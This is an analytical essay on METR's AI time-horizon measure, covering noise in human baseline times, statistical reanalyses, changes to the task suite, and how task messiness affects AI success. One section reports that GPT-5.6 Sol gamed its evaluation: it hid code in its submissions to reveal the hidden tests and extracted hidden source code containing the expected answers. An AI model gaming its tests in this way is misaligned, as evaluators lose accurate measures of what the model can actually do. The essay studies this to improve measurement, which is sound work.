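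METR can check its estimates on tasks that baseliners later completed. In its March note, METR reports that about 80% of estimates were within a factor of 4 of a task's true time, which it inferred from the baseliners' average. About 80% of the times from single attempts were within a factor of 3. Under METR's model of the noise, averaging three attempts would reduce that factor to about 1.8. In an online discussion of the data, Barry recalled hearing a worse figure for the estimates, with only 60% within a factor of 3. Korenblit refitted a model of the time horizon trend with this larger error and found that little changed.

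Even random errors in the recorded times can bias the horizons. The tasks with the longest recorded times include many whose times came out too long by chance, just as the top scorers in an exam include many who were lucky. METR therefore thinks most of its longest tasks take less time than recorded, which would make the strongest systems' horizons too long. Dropping failed human attempts has the opposite effect, biasing the horizons downward.

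To estimate the size of this bias, METR added artificial noise to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to what they would be with no noise. This suggested that the 50% horizons of the strongest systems should be about 30% shorter, though METR could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%. When it instead capped every task at eight hours, recent horizons fell by 10 to 15%.

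### Newcomers and maintainers

To find out how much longer newcomers take than people who already know the code, Kwa and colleagues used five real issues (faults or requested changes) from one of METR's own code repositories, splitting one in two to make six tasks. Maintainers, the employees who look after the code, had already resolved the issues as part of their work, and METR asked outside contractors to attempt them as well. Maintainers then gave each solution a score of 1 if they could accept it as it was, 0.75 if it had only trivial faults, 0.25 if it needed small changes first, and 0 if it needed fundamental rework.

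Four of the tasks have times for both groups. The last column shows the average score of o1, an OpenAI model with a time horizon of about 39 minutes.

| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Ratio | Contractor's score | o1's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 | 0.875 |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 5.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min (on a slight variant) | 14 | 1 | 0.85 |
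| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 0.75 | 0 |

Kwa and colleagues report that the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The ratio for issue 8 is probably too low, because the contractor's solution still needed changes after 113 minutes.

METR's formula predicts very different success rates depending on which of these times is used. For a hypothetical system with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, it predicts 90% success on issue 11 using the maintainer's time of 5 minutes, and 41% using the contractor's time of 93 minutes.

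Kwa and colleagues concluded that AI performance fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Issue 11 required only simple comments in ten files, yet three AI systems failed to complete it in about 30 runs. The maintainers' times could not have predicted this, because they spent five minutes on issue 11 and the same on two other issues that o1 did well on. By contrast, o1 did well on the two tasks the contractors finished fastest and failed the other two. With only four tasks, chance would produce that result one time in six.

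The contractors also often had trouble because they didn't know the repository's tools and techniques, whereas the AI systems knew these but had difficulty with the wider context of a real codebase. The contractors' times may therefore have predicted AI performance even though the causes of difficulty were different, and the correlation could disappear as AI systems get better at taking in a large codebase.

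The tasks in METR's suite need little context, so baseliners lose less time on them than the contractors did on the issues from METR's repository. Kwa and colleagues also think their baseliners are more skilled than the average software engineer, which makes the recorded times shorter. But a time horizon can still mislead for everyday work on an established codebase. If the ratios from METR's repository held elsewhere, a maintainer would take between 7 and 24 minutes on tasks that take a newcomer two hours.

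### Witkin's critique

Witkin considers the human times a more serious problem than the artificial nature of METR's tasks. He argues that times from about three people per task, all from the same social network, cannot show how long software engineers in general need, and calls this "unscientific in the extreme". He also finds it bizarre to pay people by the hour in a study of how long they take, since they earn more if they work slowly.

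Witkin is right that the times describe only the sort of people METR hires. But testing whether longer tasks are harder for AI systems doesn't require the average engineer's times. If METR's contacts work twice as fast as other engineers on every task, all the human times are half as long, but the order of the tasks and the ratios between their times stay the same. The small number of attempts per task is a bigger problem for this test, because it leaves a large random error in each time.

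The effect of the hourly pay is less clear. A baseliner on $80 an hour who stretches a two-hour task by an hour gains $80, but risks losing the $160 bonus for being fastest. They could earn the same $80 by starting another task. METR worried instead that its pay scheme encouraged people to give up too early. Paying some baseliners a fixed fee and others by the hour would show which effect is larger.

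Kwa does not mention Witkin in the January note but addresses some of the same points. He agrees that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's baseliners, and says that different conventions for human times could change the horizon by more than a factor of 1.25. He thinks it matters most that METR applies one convention consistently. In 2025 he had explained the small amount of data to abstractapplic, saying that METR made as few tasks as it could while still getting acceptable error bars, because good tasks are very expensive. METR had already spent more than $150,000.

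METR has also found similar trends on benchmarks in other fields, which might suggest that problems with its own baselines don't matter much. In the comments on his essay at Transformer, an online publication about AI, Witkin replied that many of the human times on those benchmarks are guesses by the people who labelled the tasks. He argues that the benchmarks share too many sources of error to confirm one another.

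### The November 2026 reanalysis

An earlier reanalysis of METR's data, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, treated the human times as exactly known, and acknowledged that this made its margins of error too narrow. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted on LessWrong on 29 November 2026, reported how much difference the uncertainty makes, allowing for the small number of attempts per task, failed attempts and tasks whose times were only estimated. AI wrote nearly all the code, which is public.

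Including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%. The increase was modest, partly because errors in individual tasks tend to cancel out and partly because the intervals were already wide, often a factor of 2 in each direction.

A systematic error has a much larger effect, because it doesn't cancel out. ErnestScribbler found that an error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A system with a recorded horizon of 4 hours could then have an actual horizon of 1 hour 44 minutes if METR's baseliners were unusually slow, or 9 hours 12 minutes if they were unusually fast. METR's March note implies a similar spread, since its standard deviation between attempts corresponds to a factor of about 2.2.

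Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. METR's tentative correction for noise would lower them by 30%, so the two adjustments could roughly cancel for the strongest systems. But they come from separate analyses, and METR's correction is very uncertain.

The doubling time, which is how long the horizon takes to double, changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried.

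### Why the trend can survive

If METR's human times were all wrong by the same factor, each system's horizon would be wrong by that factor too, because its successes and failures would not change. The ratio between any two systems' horizons would stay the same, and so would the doubling time. For example, if one system has a horizon of 1 hour and another, released 21 months later, has a horizon of 8 hours, the horizon has doubled three times, or once every seven months. If METR had recorded all the times at half their length, the horizons would be 30 minutes and 4 hours, which is still three doublings in 21 months.

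An error that grows with task length changes the trend, but how much depends on the range of lengths. METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If the measured times were right for the shortest tasks but only half the true times for the longest, the real range would be about 14 doublings, and the true doubling time would be about 7% shorter than the measured one. Kwa argues from this wide range that even errors related to task length would not affect the long-run trend much.

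The same error matters more over a shorter range. Going from one hour to eight hours takes only three doublings, so if the whole twofold error arose there, the true increase would be four doublings and the true doubling time would be a quarter shorter. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham has pointed out that most of METR's longer tasks don't have baselines. If METR's estimates for them are consistently too high or too low, it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

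Kwa and colleagues suspected an error of this kind when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from public software projects. Its human times are estimates for an engineer who has spent a few hours getting to know the code. These estimates were shorter than the times METR's contractors took, especially for the easiest tasks. That makes the horizons of weaker systems too short, so growth looks too fast. The horizon on SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024, and the short estimates may explain part of the difference.

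Stronger baseliners may have done the harder tasks, which might bias the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test this. It could happen if METR gives difficult tasks to its best people, or if only the best people succeed at them. The long tasks would then have shorter times than if the people who did the short tasks had done them too. METR would be underestimating the horizons of the strongest AI systems, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one. An analyst could test for this bias by using records of who attempted which task to compare the same people on short and long tasks, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data.

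## How well human time predicts AI success on software tasks

On average, AI systems do worse on the tasks in METR's suite that take humans longer. Kwa and colleagues averaged each task's success rate over all the systems they tested and compared it with the logarithm of the task's human completion time. Average success fell by about 7 percentage points each time human time doubled, or about 28 points from a one-minute task to a 16-minute one. The logarithm of human time accounted for 83% of the variation in average success between tasks (R² = 0.83).

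Much of that figure depends on the SWAA tasks, which take less than a minute. The first version of GPT-4 succeeded at 98% of them but only 23% of the longer HCAST tasks, while GPT-3 succeeded at 65% of the SWAA tasks and none of the HCAST tasks. Almost any property that differed between the two sets would therefore correlate with success. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) suspected that the relation was much weaker for tasks longer than a minute, and a commenter on the essay repeated the calculation without SWAA, using AI-written code. The R² fell to 0.51, though average success still dropped by almost as much with each doubling of human time.

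Thomas Kwa replied that R² always falls when the range of task lengths narrows. If every task took 47 minutes, human time could explain none of the differences between them, and R² would be zero. The steady drop per doubling supports his reply. But today's systems succeed at nearly every SWAA task, so their horizons depend on the longer tasks, where human time accounts for only about half of the variation. Predicting whether one system will succeed at one task is even harder, because averaging over many systems removes much of the noise.

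### Converting human time into difficulty

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this on the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks of the current suite. They started from a version of METR's curve in which all systems share one slope, and replaced the logarithm of human time with a function f of that logarithm:

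log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · f(log₂(t))

The function f is a spline, a smooth curve made of several pieces, which can be steep in some places and flat in others but never goes down. Each system has its own a, but all systems share b and f, so f converts human time into difficulty for AI systems in general. METR had also tried splines, with a separate one for each system, but these predicted no better than the simpler curve.

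A second model gives each task a latent difficulty of its own, θ:

θ = f(log₂(t)) + family effect + task effect

The family effect makes all variants of one puzzle harder or easier together, and the task effect applies to a single task, so two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. A system's log-odds of success are a − bθ, where θ is the task's difficulty. To get a success curve from this model, Nguyen and Fithian average over the family and task effects that a new task might have.

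A more flexible curve nearly always fits existing data better, so they tested each model on data it had not been fitted to. They divided the task families into five groups, fitted each model to four, predicted the results on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been left out once. Splitting by family prevents a model from being tested on one variant of a puzzle after being fitted to the others.

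Nguyen and Fithian compared the models using four scores. Two of them, the log score and the Brier score, measure how far the predicted probabilities were from the actual successes and failures. The other two assess the 50% and 80% horizons directly, penalizing failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and successes on longer ones. They computed each score with three weightings: equal weight for all tasks, equal weight for all task families, and METR's compromise between the two. Both of their models did better than the straight-line version on all 12 resulting metrics.

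The 12 metrics come from the same results, so they are not independent confirmations. Most of the gain comes from six systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. For most systems taken individually, the improvement is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and for the strongest systems the three curves are nearly identical. The new models therefore change the time horizons estimated for earlier systems more than those for the latest ones.

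### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian find that human time predicts difficulty well overall. They compare their fitted curve with a line steep enough for human time to explain half of the variation in latent difficulty, and the curve compares well over most of the range. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, though, the curve is nearly flat, so tasks of very different lengths are about equally hard.

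The same tenfold increase in horizon can require a small or a large gain in success rate, depending on how steeply success falls with task length. Suppose, as an invented example, that the log-odds of success fall by 0.3 between 3-minute and 30-minute tasks, but by 2 between 30-minute and 5-hour tasks. A system with a 3-minute horizon then already succeeds at 43% of 30-minute tasks, so it only has to raise that to 50% to reach a 30-minute horizon. A system with a 30-minute horizon succeeds at 12% of 5-hour tasks and has to raise that to 50% to reach a 5-hour horizon.

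Nguyen and Fithian find that systems with time horizons of 4 and 15 minutes have nearly the same chances of success on tasks of every length. The gap between them is much smaller than for similar jumps elsewhere on the scale. Equal jumps in human time therefore don't represent equal changes in ability across the scale, and within this flat stretch human time also predicts success poorly.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical essay, argues that METR's confidence intervals are too wide to distinguish GPT-4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a plainly more capable model that Anthropic released 15 months later. On the original suite, the two had horizons of about 5 and 18 minutes. Wide intervals are to be expected where the curve is flat, because a small change in success rate there changes the horizon a lot. The two models' success rates on HCAST, 23% and 38%, separate them more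 clearly. METR also notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more certain than the separate intervals suggest, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon together.

Nguyen and Fithian don't explain why the curve flattens. One possible cause is the overhead that Kwa and colleagues found on short tasks, where people spent much of their time reading the instructions. If this overhead varies between tasks, a recorded 12 minutes could include 3 minutes of real work on one task and 9 on another, so recorded time would be a poor guide to difficulty. A constant overhead would instead make the curve steeper, because it brings the recorded times closer together. METR could test this explanation by timing the reading and the work separately. The flat stretch could also be an accident of which tasks METR collected at those lengths.

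Jonas Moss had fitted a similar model to METR's data in February 2026, in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. He saw little curvature and thought a straight line fit decently, although the tasks were more scattered around it than he would have liked. He judged this by looking at the fitted difficulties, while Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve on tasks that had not been used to fit it, so their result is stronger evidence.

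### What METR's number measures

In the formula above, a is a system's ability score. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the ability scores from their second model using two constants, chosen to fit the logarithms of METR's horizons as closely as possible. The two sets of numbers were almost identical (R² of 0.996), a closer match than between METR's horizons and the horizons from their own model.

This happens because METR's method doesn't convert difficulty back into human time. METR assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line, which makes the logarithm of the horizon a/b. If difficulty instead follows the curve f, the difficulty at which the system succeeds half the time has to be converted back into human time, which gives f⁻¹(a/b). Since a depends on a system's results on every task in the suite, a flat stretch that affects only some of the tasks hardly changes its value.

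Some agreement was likely anyway, since both sets of numbers summarise the same successes and failures. But they would have agreed less if the curve had been further from a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that METR may be measuring ability without intending to. They argue that if the true relation is not a straight line, METR's figure is still a valuable measurement but should not be called a time horizon.

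shash42 had reached a similar conclusion with a cruder method. He ignored which tasks each system had solved and used only its overall success rate on HCAST, the lengths of the tasks, and a fixed slope of 0.7. This was enough to recover METR's trend. One commenter explained why. If task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, a system that solves 70% of the tasks will have a horizon close to the length that 70% of the tasks fall below. The conversion can turn small differences in score into large differences in time. Another commenter pointed out that o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 66%, 70% and 75% on METR's tasks, yet the horizon of Opus 4.5 was about double GPT-5's and triple o3's.

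The gap between two systems on METR's chart therefore comes mostly from how many tasks each one solves, and the human times convert that gap into minutes and hours. A smooth trend in horizons is no evidence that longer tasks are harder, because shash42's calculation would have produced the same trend if the systems had solved the long tasks and failed the short ones. Testing whether human time tracks difficulty requires a comparison between tasks, such as the spline.

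### Why repeated runs agree

In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, a system either succeeded every time or failed every time. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that this share would be about 60% if the straight-line curve gave the right probability for every task and the runs were independent. Even 60% is high, because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given system.

The gap is clearest near the horizon. Six independent runs with a 50% chance of success would all have the same outcome only about 3% of the time, but GPT-5's runs all succeeded or all failed on roughly two thirds of the tasks near its horizon. A 50% success rate therefore reflects which tasks a system can solve more than luck in single attempts. If a system fails a task at its horizon, a second attempt is probably less than 50% likely to succeed.

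Unanimous runs also suggest that human time leaves out much of what makes a task hard for AI. If it captured everything, all tasks at a system's horizon would be close to coin flips. Instead, some other feature of the task determines the outcome, and the outcome is the same on most runs. Part of what human time misses is difficulty that AI systems share. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between different systems' success across tasks, although task length produces some of that agreement. But even after giving each task its own difficulty, Nguyen and Fithian needed an extra term for the similarity of repeated runs, so one difficulty per task and one ability per system do not fully describe which systems solve which tasks.

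A system that has failed a task six times will probably fail it a seventh time, whereas it could pass or fail a new task of the same length. Repeated runs on one task therefore add less evidence than the same number of runs on different tasks.

### Five questions about validity

METR's approach would work with any outside quantity in place of human time. Nguyen and Fithian propose five questions for judging whether such a measure captures the ability it is supposed to:

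1. Do the tasks represent real tasks, so that solving them shows the kind of ability we care about?
2. Do one difficulty per task and one ability per system describe the results well, or would a model with more numbers do significantly better?
3. Does the outside quantity have an objective meaning that is the same for every task and suits the purpose, and are its measurements accurate?
4. Does it predict how difficult tasks are, and therefore whether AI systems succeed at them? (This is predictiveness.)
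5. Does it have the same relation to difficulty everywhere on the scale, so that equal differences between systems mean the same thing? (This is comparability.)

Nguyen and Fithian assume that the answer to the first three questions is yes and test only the last two. On METR's suite, human time does well on the fourth question overall but poorly for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, and this weakness causes the trouble with the fifth. The errors in METR's human times bear on the third question, and the unanimous runs are some evidence against a simple yes to the second.

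Even if human time predicts AI success well on the present suite, it may not on a future one. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the same linear relationship between difficulty and human time would hold for tasks longer than METR's. Difficulty could level off for tasks that take more than a day's work, or it could climb steeply. Checking a straight-line model would not reveal such a change, so they recommend publishing a plot of latent difficulty against human time alongside the horizons.

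### Changing the tasks

In January 2026, METR replaced its original suite with Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the description or human time of 53 others, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or systems could easily get credit without doing the work. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR has times from baseliners for only five of the 31. METR then recalculated the horizons of systems it had already tested.

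| System | Horizon on the original suite | Horizon on the current suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

METR had also changed the software that runs the tests, but it attributes only a small part of the differences to that. It thinks the new tasks probably cover a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them. Because the estimates for older systems fell and those for newer ones rose, the doubling time for the period since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days for largely the same systems.

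If human time captured all of a task's difficulty, swapping in other tasks of known length would change models' time horizons only by chance. METR reports that the new values generally lie within the old confidence intervals. But those intervals reflect the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks had stayed the same. The flat stretch may explain the large changes for the two GPT-4 versions, but not the large change for GPT-5.

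shash42 looked at how few tasks there are at the lengths that matter. In 2025 the best systems' horizons were mostly between one and four hours, and the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours, yet METR put its horizon at 59 minutes. It had failed every task between two and four hours, and those failures pulled the whole curve down.

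Only six tasks were in that range. shash42 suspects that Claude failed them because most were cybersecurity contests, in which players break into a system to find hidden text. Developers were wary of training models for hacking in early 2025. If he is right, the 59 minutes partly reflected the subject of those six tasks. A developer could then raise its system's horizon by training it on cybersecurity, without making it better at long tasks in general. The HCAST paper describes the subject of every task, so developers could easily tell what to train on. shash42 argues that METR measures exactly the skills developers are already trying to improve, because they concentrate on cybersecurity and machine learning for their own reasons. He does not accuse anyone of deliberately training to raise their horizon.

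Several commenters responded to his doubts about the curve. A METR employee fitted straight lines to the success rates instead, and another commenter estimated each horizon using only tasks of similar length. Both still found exponential growth, with wider margins of error. These checks don't address the narrow choice of subjects, and a co-author of METR's paper agreed that the number and range of tasks was one of the main limitations.

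A later test by Alexander Barry, the statistician who wrote METR's March note on modelling, shows that a few tasks can still change a model's time horizon substantially. About 15% of the current suite is public, and Barry recalculated the horizons using only the private tasks. Most changed by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from removing the five RE-Bench tasks, in which the goal is to get the best possible result on a machine learning problem. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these tasks, at which Opus 4.5 had never succeeded.

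Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. He noted that Opus 4.6 seems particularly good at optimisation problems in general. Since RE-Bench tasks count as eight hours each, being good at this one kind of problem made the model appear able to do longer work.

### Changing the curve

Barry also fitted about ten other curves to the same results. Some allowed for occasional failures on very easy tasks, and some made no assumption about the shape. He compared them by how well they predicted a system's results on a family of tasks he had left out of the fit. METR's formula with one slope for all systems did best, which is why Nguyen and Fithian used it as their starting point. Several others did about as well as METR's version, in which each system has its own slope.

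The data aren't enough to determine which curve relating human time to AI success is right, but the choice matters for the strongest systems, whose time horizons are close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite. For Opus 4.6, reasonable curves gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of 2. The choice of tasks and the noise in human times add to this uncertainty, so estimates for a single system vary widely.

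| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's curve, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| One slope for all systems, all tasks | about 8 h 20 min |
| METR's curve, corrected for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| METR's curve, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| METR's curve, private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min |

After Barry applied his rough correction for noise, four different curves gave horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, so some of the disagreement between curves seems to come from errors in the human times. He found that most reasonable changes lower the latest 50% horizons but leave them within METR's confidence intervals. He counts the choice of tasks among the biggest uncertainties, along with the fact that human time is "a very imperfect proxy" for difficulty.

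Moss tried to work out how the imperfect link between human time and difficulty affects the 80% horizon. In his reanalysis, difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time, but each task can be harder or easier than its length suggests. This let him express a task's difficulty as the length of an average task that is equally hard. For a sizeable share of the tasks, that length was about 22 times the actual human time.

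With so much scatter, an 80% horizon can mean two things. Moss calls it typical if it is the length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length, and marginal if it is the length at which the system succeeds at 80% of all tasks of that length. Suppose a system has odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, on an average one-hour task. If its odds are 16 times better on an easier one-hour task and 16 times worse on a harder one, its success rates on those tasks are 98% and 20%, and its average over the three is 66%. The easier task can add at most 20 points, while the harder one takes away 60, so the marginal 80% horizon has to be shorter than an hour. At 50%, the gains and losses balance, so the two definitions agree.

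Moss estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a typical 80% horizon of about 21 minutes, which describes average tasks, and a marginal 80% horizon of 0.8 minutes, which describes tasks in general. METR's figure was 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR was overstating 80% horizons roughly tenfold, because users want to know about tasks in general and METR had described average tasks.

Kwa and Barry objected in the comments that METR fits its curve to all tasks of a given length at once, so the scatter has already flattened the curve and the result is closer to Moss's marginal horizon. Moss agreed that he had been wrong to call METR's figures typical, but he did not think they were marginal either. Barry's own model, which used the marginal definition, gave 80% horizons for recent systems that were about twice as long as METR's. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's marginal estimate was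 5 minutes, while METR's figure was 42 minutes.

Barry suspected that the difference came from tasks for which METR had only estimated the human time. Moss treated those tasks like any others. If an estimate is much too short, the task will look surprisingly hard for its length, and Moss's model will count the error as real variation in difficulty. Better timing would make human time a better predictor of success if most of the scatter comes from poor estimates, but not if it comes from the tasks themselves.

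### When a system cheats

All of these analyses assume that METR can tell a success from a failure. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often exploited faults in the test environment or used forbidden methods. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run with its standard scaffold.

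| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data on several of the long tasks most useful for measuring a strong system. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. METR instead used other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of competing models.

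All three rules for scoring runs with cheating are flawed. Counting these runs as failures may understate what the model could have done honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with a day's programming that it didn't do. Leaving them out assumes that the model cheats equally often on tasks it could and couldn't have solved, but it may cheat mostly on tasks that are hard for it.

Human time measures how long the intended work takes a person. The difficulty of finding a hidden answer depends on how well METR hid it, and the answer to a 20-hour task may be no harder to find than the answer to a 20-minute one. For a system that looks for such shortcuts, human time can fail to predict difficulty even when METR has timed people accurately. METR adds that the wording of the instructions and scaffold prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so changing a few sentences could change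 the model's time horizon.

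## Messy tasks and tasks that need judgement

GPT-5.6 Sol could pass tasks by extracting hidden answers because a program scored its work. Automatic scoring is one of several ways METR's tasks are tidier than ordinary work. If messy work is harder for AI systems than tidy work that takes people equally long, a time horizon measured on METR's tasks will overstate what the systems can do elsewhere.

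### How the tasks differ from ordinary work

Kwa and colleagues list five differences between their tasks and real ones. A program scores every task, so solutions must be in a form it can check, which leaves little room for open-ended work or sensible value judgements. No task involves coordinating or competing with other people or AI systems. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource. There are also few tasks in which a single mistake can ruin the attempt, as a blunder can in chess. METR avoided tasks of this last kind partly to save money, since it pays baseliners for their attempts. Finally, the environment mostly stays the same unless the system changes it, while in a real company a colleague may be editing the same code.

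Witkin quotes this list to support his view that many of the tasks are extremely unrealistic. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that people at work often don't know at the start what needs doing, that their goals change along the way, and that they may disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well. He expects these complications to matter more as AI systems take on tasks that last weeks or months. Employers have trouble judging human workers in these situations too, so it isn't obvious what standard an AI system should meet.

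### Scoring messiness

To find out whether such features matter, Kwa and colleagues drew up 16 yes-or-no factors. Two contractors and a researcher labelled each HCAST and RE-Bench task, and the number of factors that applied is the task's messiness score.

| Factor | A task scores a point if |
|---|---|
| Real-life source | it comes from a real problem or represents a whole real task, and nobody has simplified it |
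| Limited resource | success depends on using something scarce wisely, such as a fixed number of guesses |
| Hard to reset | the system cannot easily return to the starting state |
| Irreversible mistakes | a fairly weak human performer would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering their score in the first half of the work |
| Changing environment | things that affect success change even if the system does nothing |
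| Unclear causes | it is hard to tell whether an effect came from the system's own actions |
| Scoring by people | a program alone does not determine the score |
| Implied requirements | a solution could satisfy the instructions and still be useless, and the scoring checks for this |
| Vague scoring rules | uncertainty about the scoring makes the best course of action unclear |
| Opponents | other agents or programs exploit weak play |
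| No answer checker | the task gives the system no ready way to check its answer |
| Real-time coordination | the system must coordinate with others or manage several processes at once |
| Self-modification | the system must change part of itself or build itself a tool |
| Self-improvement | the system must make itself permanently better at a wide range of tasks |
| Information seeking | the system must find out things it could not be expected to know |
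| Novelty | an unusual constraint causes much of the difficulty |

METR's tasks scored an average of 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so even METR's messiest tasks are less messy than some fairly ordinary intellectual work.

A program scores all of METR's tasks, so the messiness factor for human scoring can hardly have varied between them. The messiness score therefore can't show how much harder a task becomes when success depends on someone's judgement.

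### What messiness did to success rates

Kwa and colleagues took each HCAST task's average success rate and subtracted the rate they would expect from its human completion time. The difference fell by about 8 percentage points for each extra point of messiness, and messiness accounted for about a quarter of its variation (R² = 0.25). Features that a person can see in advance therefore predict some of the difference in difficulty between tasks of equal length.

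On tasks shorter than an hour, AI success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner group. Success rates on the messier tasks showed no sign of a plateau.

Critics of the time horizon tend to stress that AI systems do worse on messy work. Naam, for example, cites company records as evidence that horizons on messy real work are far shorter than benchmarks suggest. Defenders, such as Kwa and colleagues, tend to stress that systems have improved equally on messier and less messy tasks. They found little evidence in their checks of slower progress on somewhat more realistic tasks, but they don't rule out meaningfully slower progress across the full range of a software engineer's work.

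The 8-point figure could be too low or too high. Messier tasks in the suite also tend to be longer, so by subtracting the effect of length first, Kwa and colleagues probably also removed some of the effect of messiness, which would make the figure too low. But they chose factors they expected to give current models trouble, and they acknowledge that this may exaggerate the relation. They expect the score to work less well for models released long before or long after the study.

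Long tasks also tend to be messier, which may be part of why human time predicts failure. Suppose, as an invented example, that messiness rose by 0.4 points with each doubling of human time. At 8 percentage points of success lost per point of messiness, this would explain about 3 of the 7 percentage points by which average success falls with each doubling. Human time would then predict failure less well on long tasks that were clean.

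### Making one task messier

A correlation across different tasks can't show what happens when the same task becomes messier. Kwa and colleagues tested this by making one HCAST task messier. In the original task, the system searches folders for a fact in a research report. They replaced the folder names with random numbers, gave the files meaningless names such as "final", and no longer told the system which report held the answer.

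| Version | Human time | o1's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 minutes | 34% |
| Scrambled names | 53 minutes | 50% |

The change more than doubled the human time, but o1 did better. With a slope of 0.6, METR's formula would have predicted a fall from 34% to about 21%. The original instructions referred to the "AR report", but the file was called "ARA report", so o1 often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing, and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more broadly and found the report more often.

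This is a single task, and its result depends on an accident of naming. But it shows that a feature that looks messy to people and slows them down doesn't always make a task harder for an AI system.

Kwa and colleagues read through the systems' attempts and got a more specific idea of what does cause trouble. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required the system to work out a hidden mathematical function while using tests sparingly. Without an easy way to check an answer, the systems often couldn't tell whether they were right. They also tended to start without looking up the information they needed. When a task supplied the documentation for an unfamiliar programming interface, they usually guessed at the commands and read the documentation only after an error. In 16 of 32 failures, o1 gave up early or submitted an answer without checking it.

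All these problems are less serious when the environment alerts the system to its mistakes. A programming error produces a message within seconds, but a misunderstood request may go unnoticed until somebody complains. Neither human completion time nor the number of steps in a task reflects this difference.

### When people judge the work

Automatic scoring can accept work that people wouldn't want. Kwa and colleagues give the example of training a good small language model to meet explicit accuracy targets. A model that met the targets but took a minute to produce each token (a word or part of a word) would be useless for most purposes. A human reviewer would notice the delay, but a scoring program would pass the model unless its author had included a check for speed.

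METR did not restrict the issues from its own code repository to ones that a program could check, and maintainers reviewed the solutions by hand. Only four of these issues have contractors' times. For those four, we can compare the maintainers' scores with the success rates that METR's formula predicts from the times. The predictions below use each system's horizon on METR's automatically scored tasks and assume a slope of 0.6.

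| System | Horizon on METR's tasks | Predicted success rate | Average score from maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 minutes | 13% | 0.09 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (later version) | 29 minutes | 28% | 0.36 |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 33% | 0.43 |

The maintainers' scores are about the same as the predictions. They would be well below them if human review were much stricter than automatic scoring. Four issues are too few to be sure, and the scores are a little generous because a solution that still needed small changes earned 0.25. The predictions were also far off in both directions on single issues, which the averages don't show. Still, this is some evidence that the time a newcomer takes can already reflect part of the difficulty of real code, even when people judge the results.

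When different maintainers scored the same work, their scores correlated at 0.88 to 0.91, but contractors' scores correlated at only 0.5 to 0.6. For human review, METR would therefore need people who know the project, and they are scarce.

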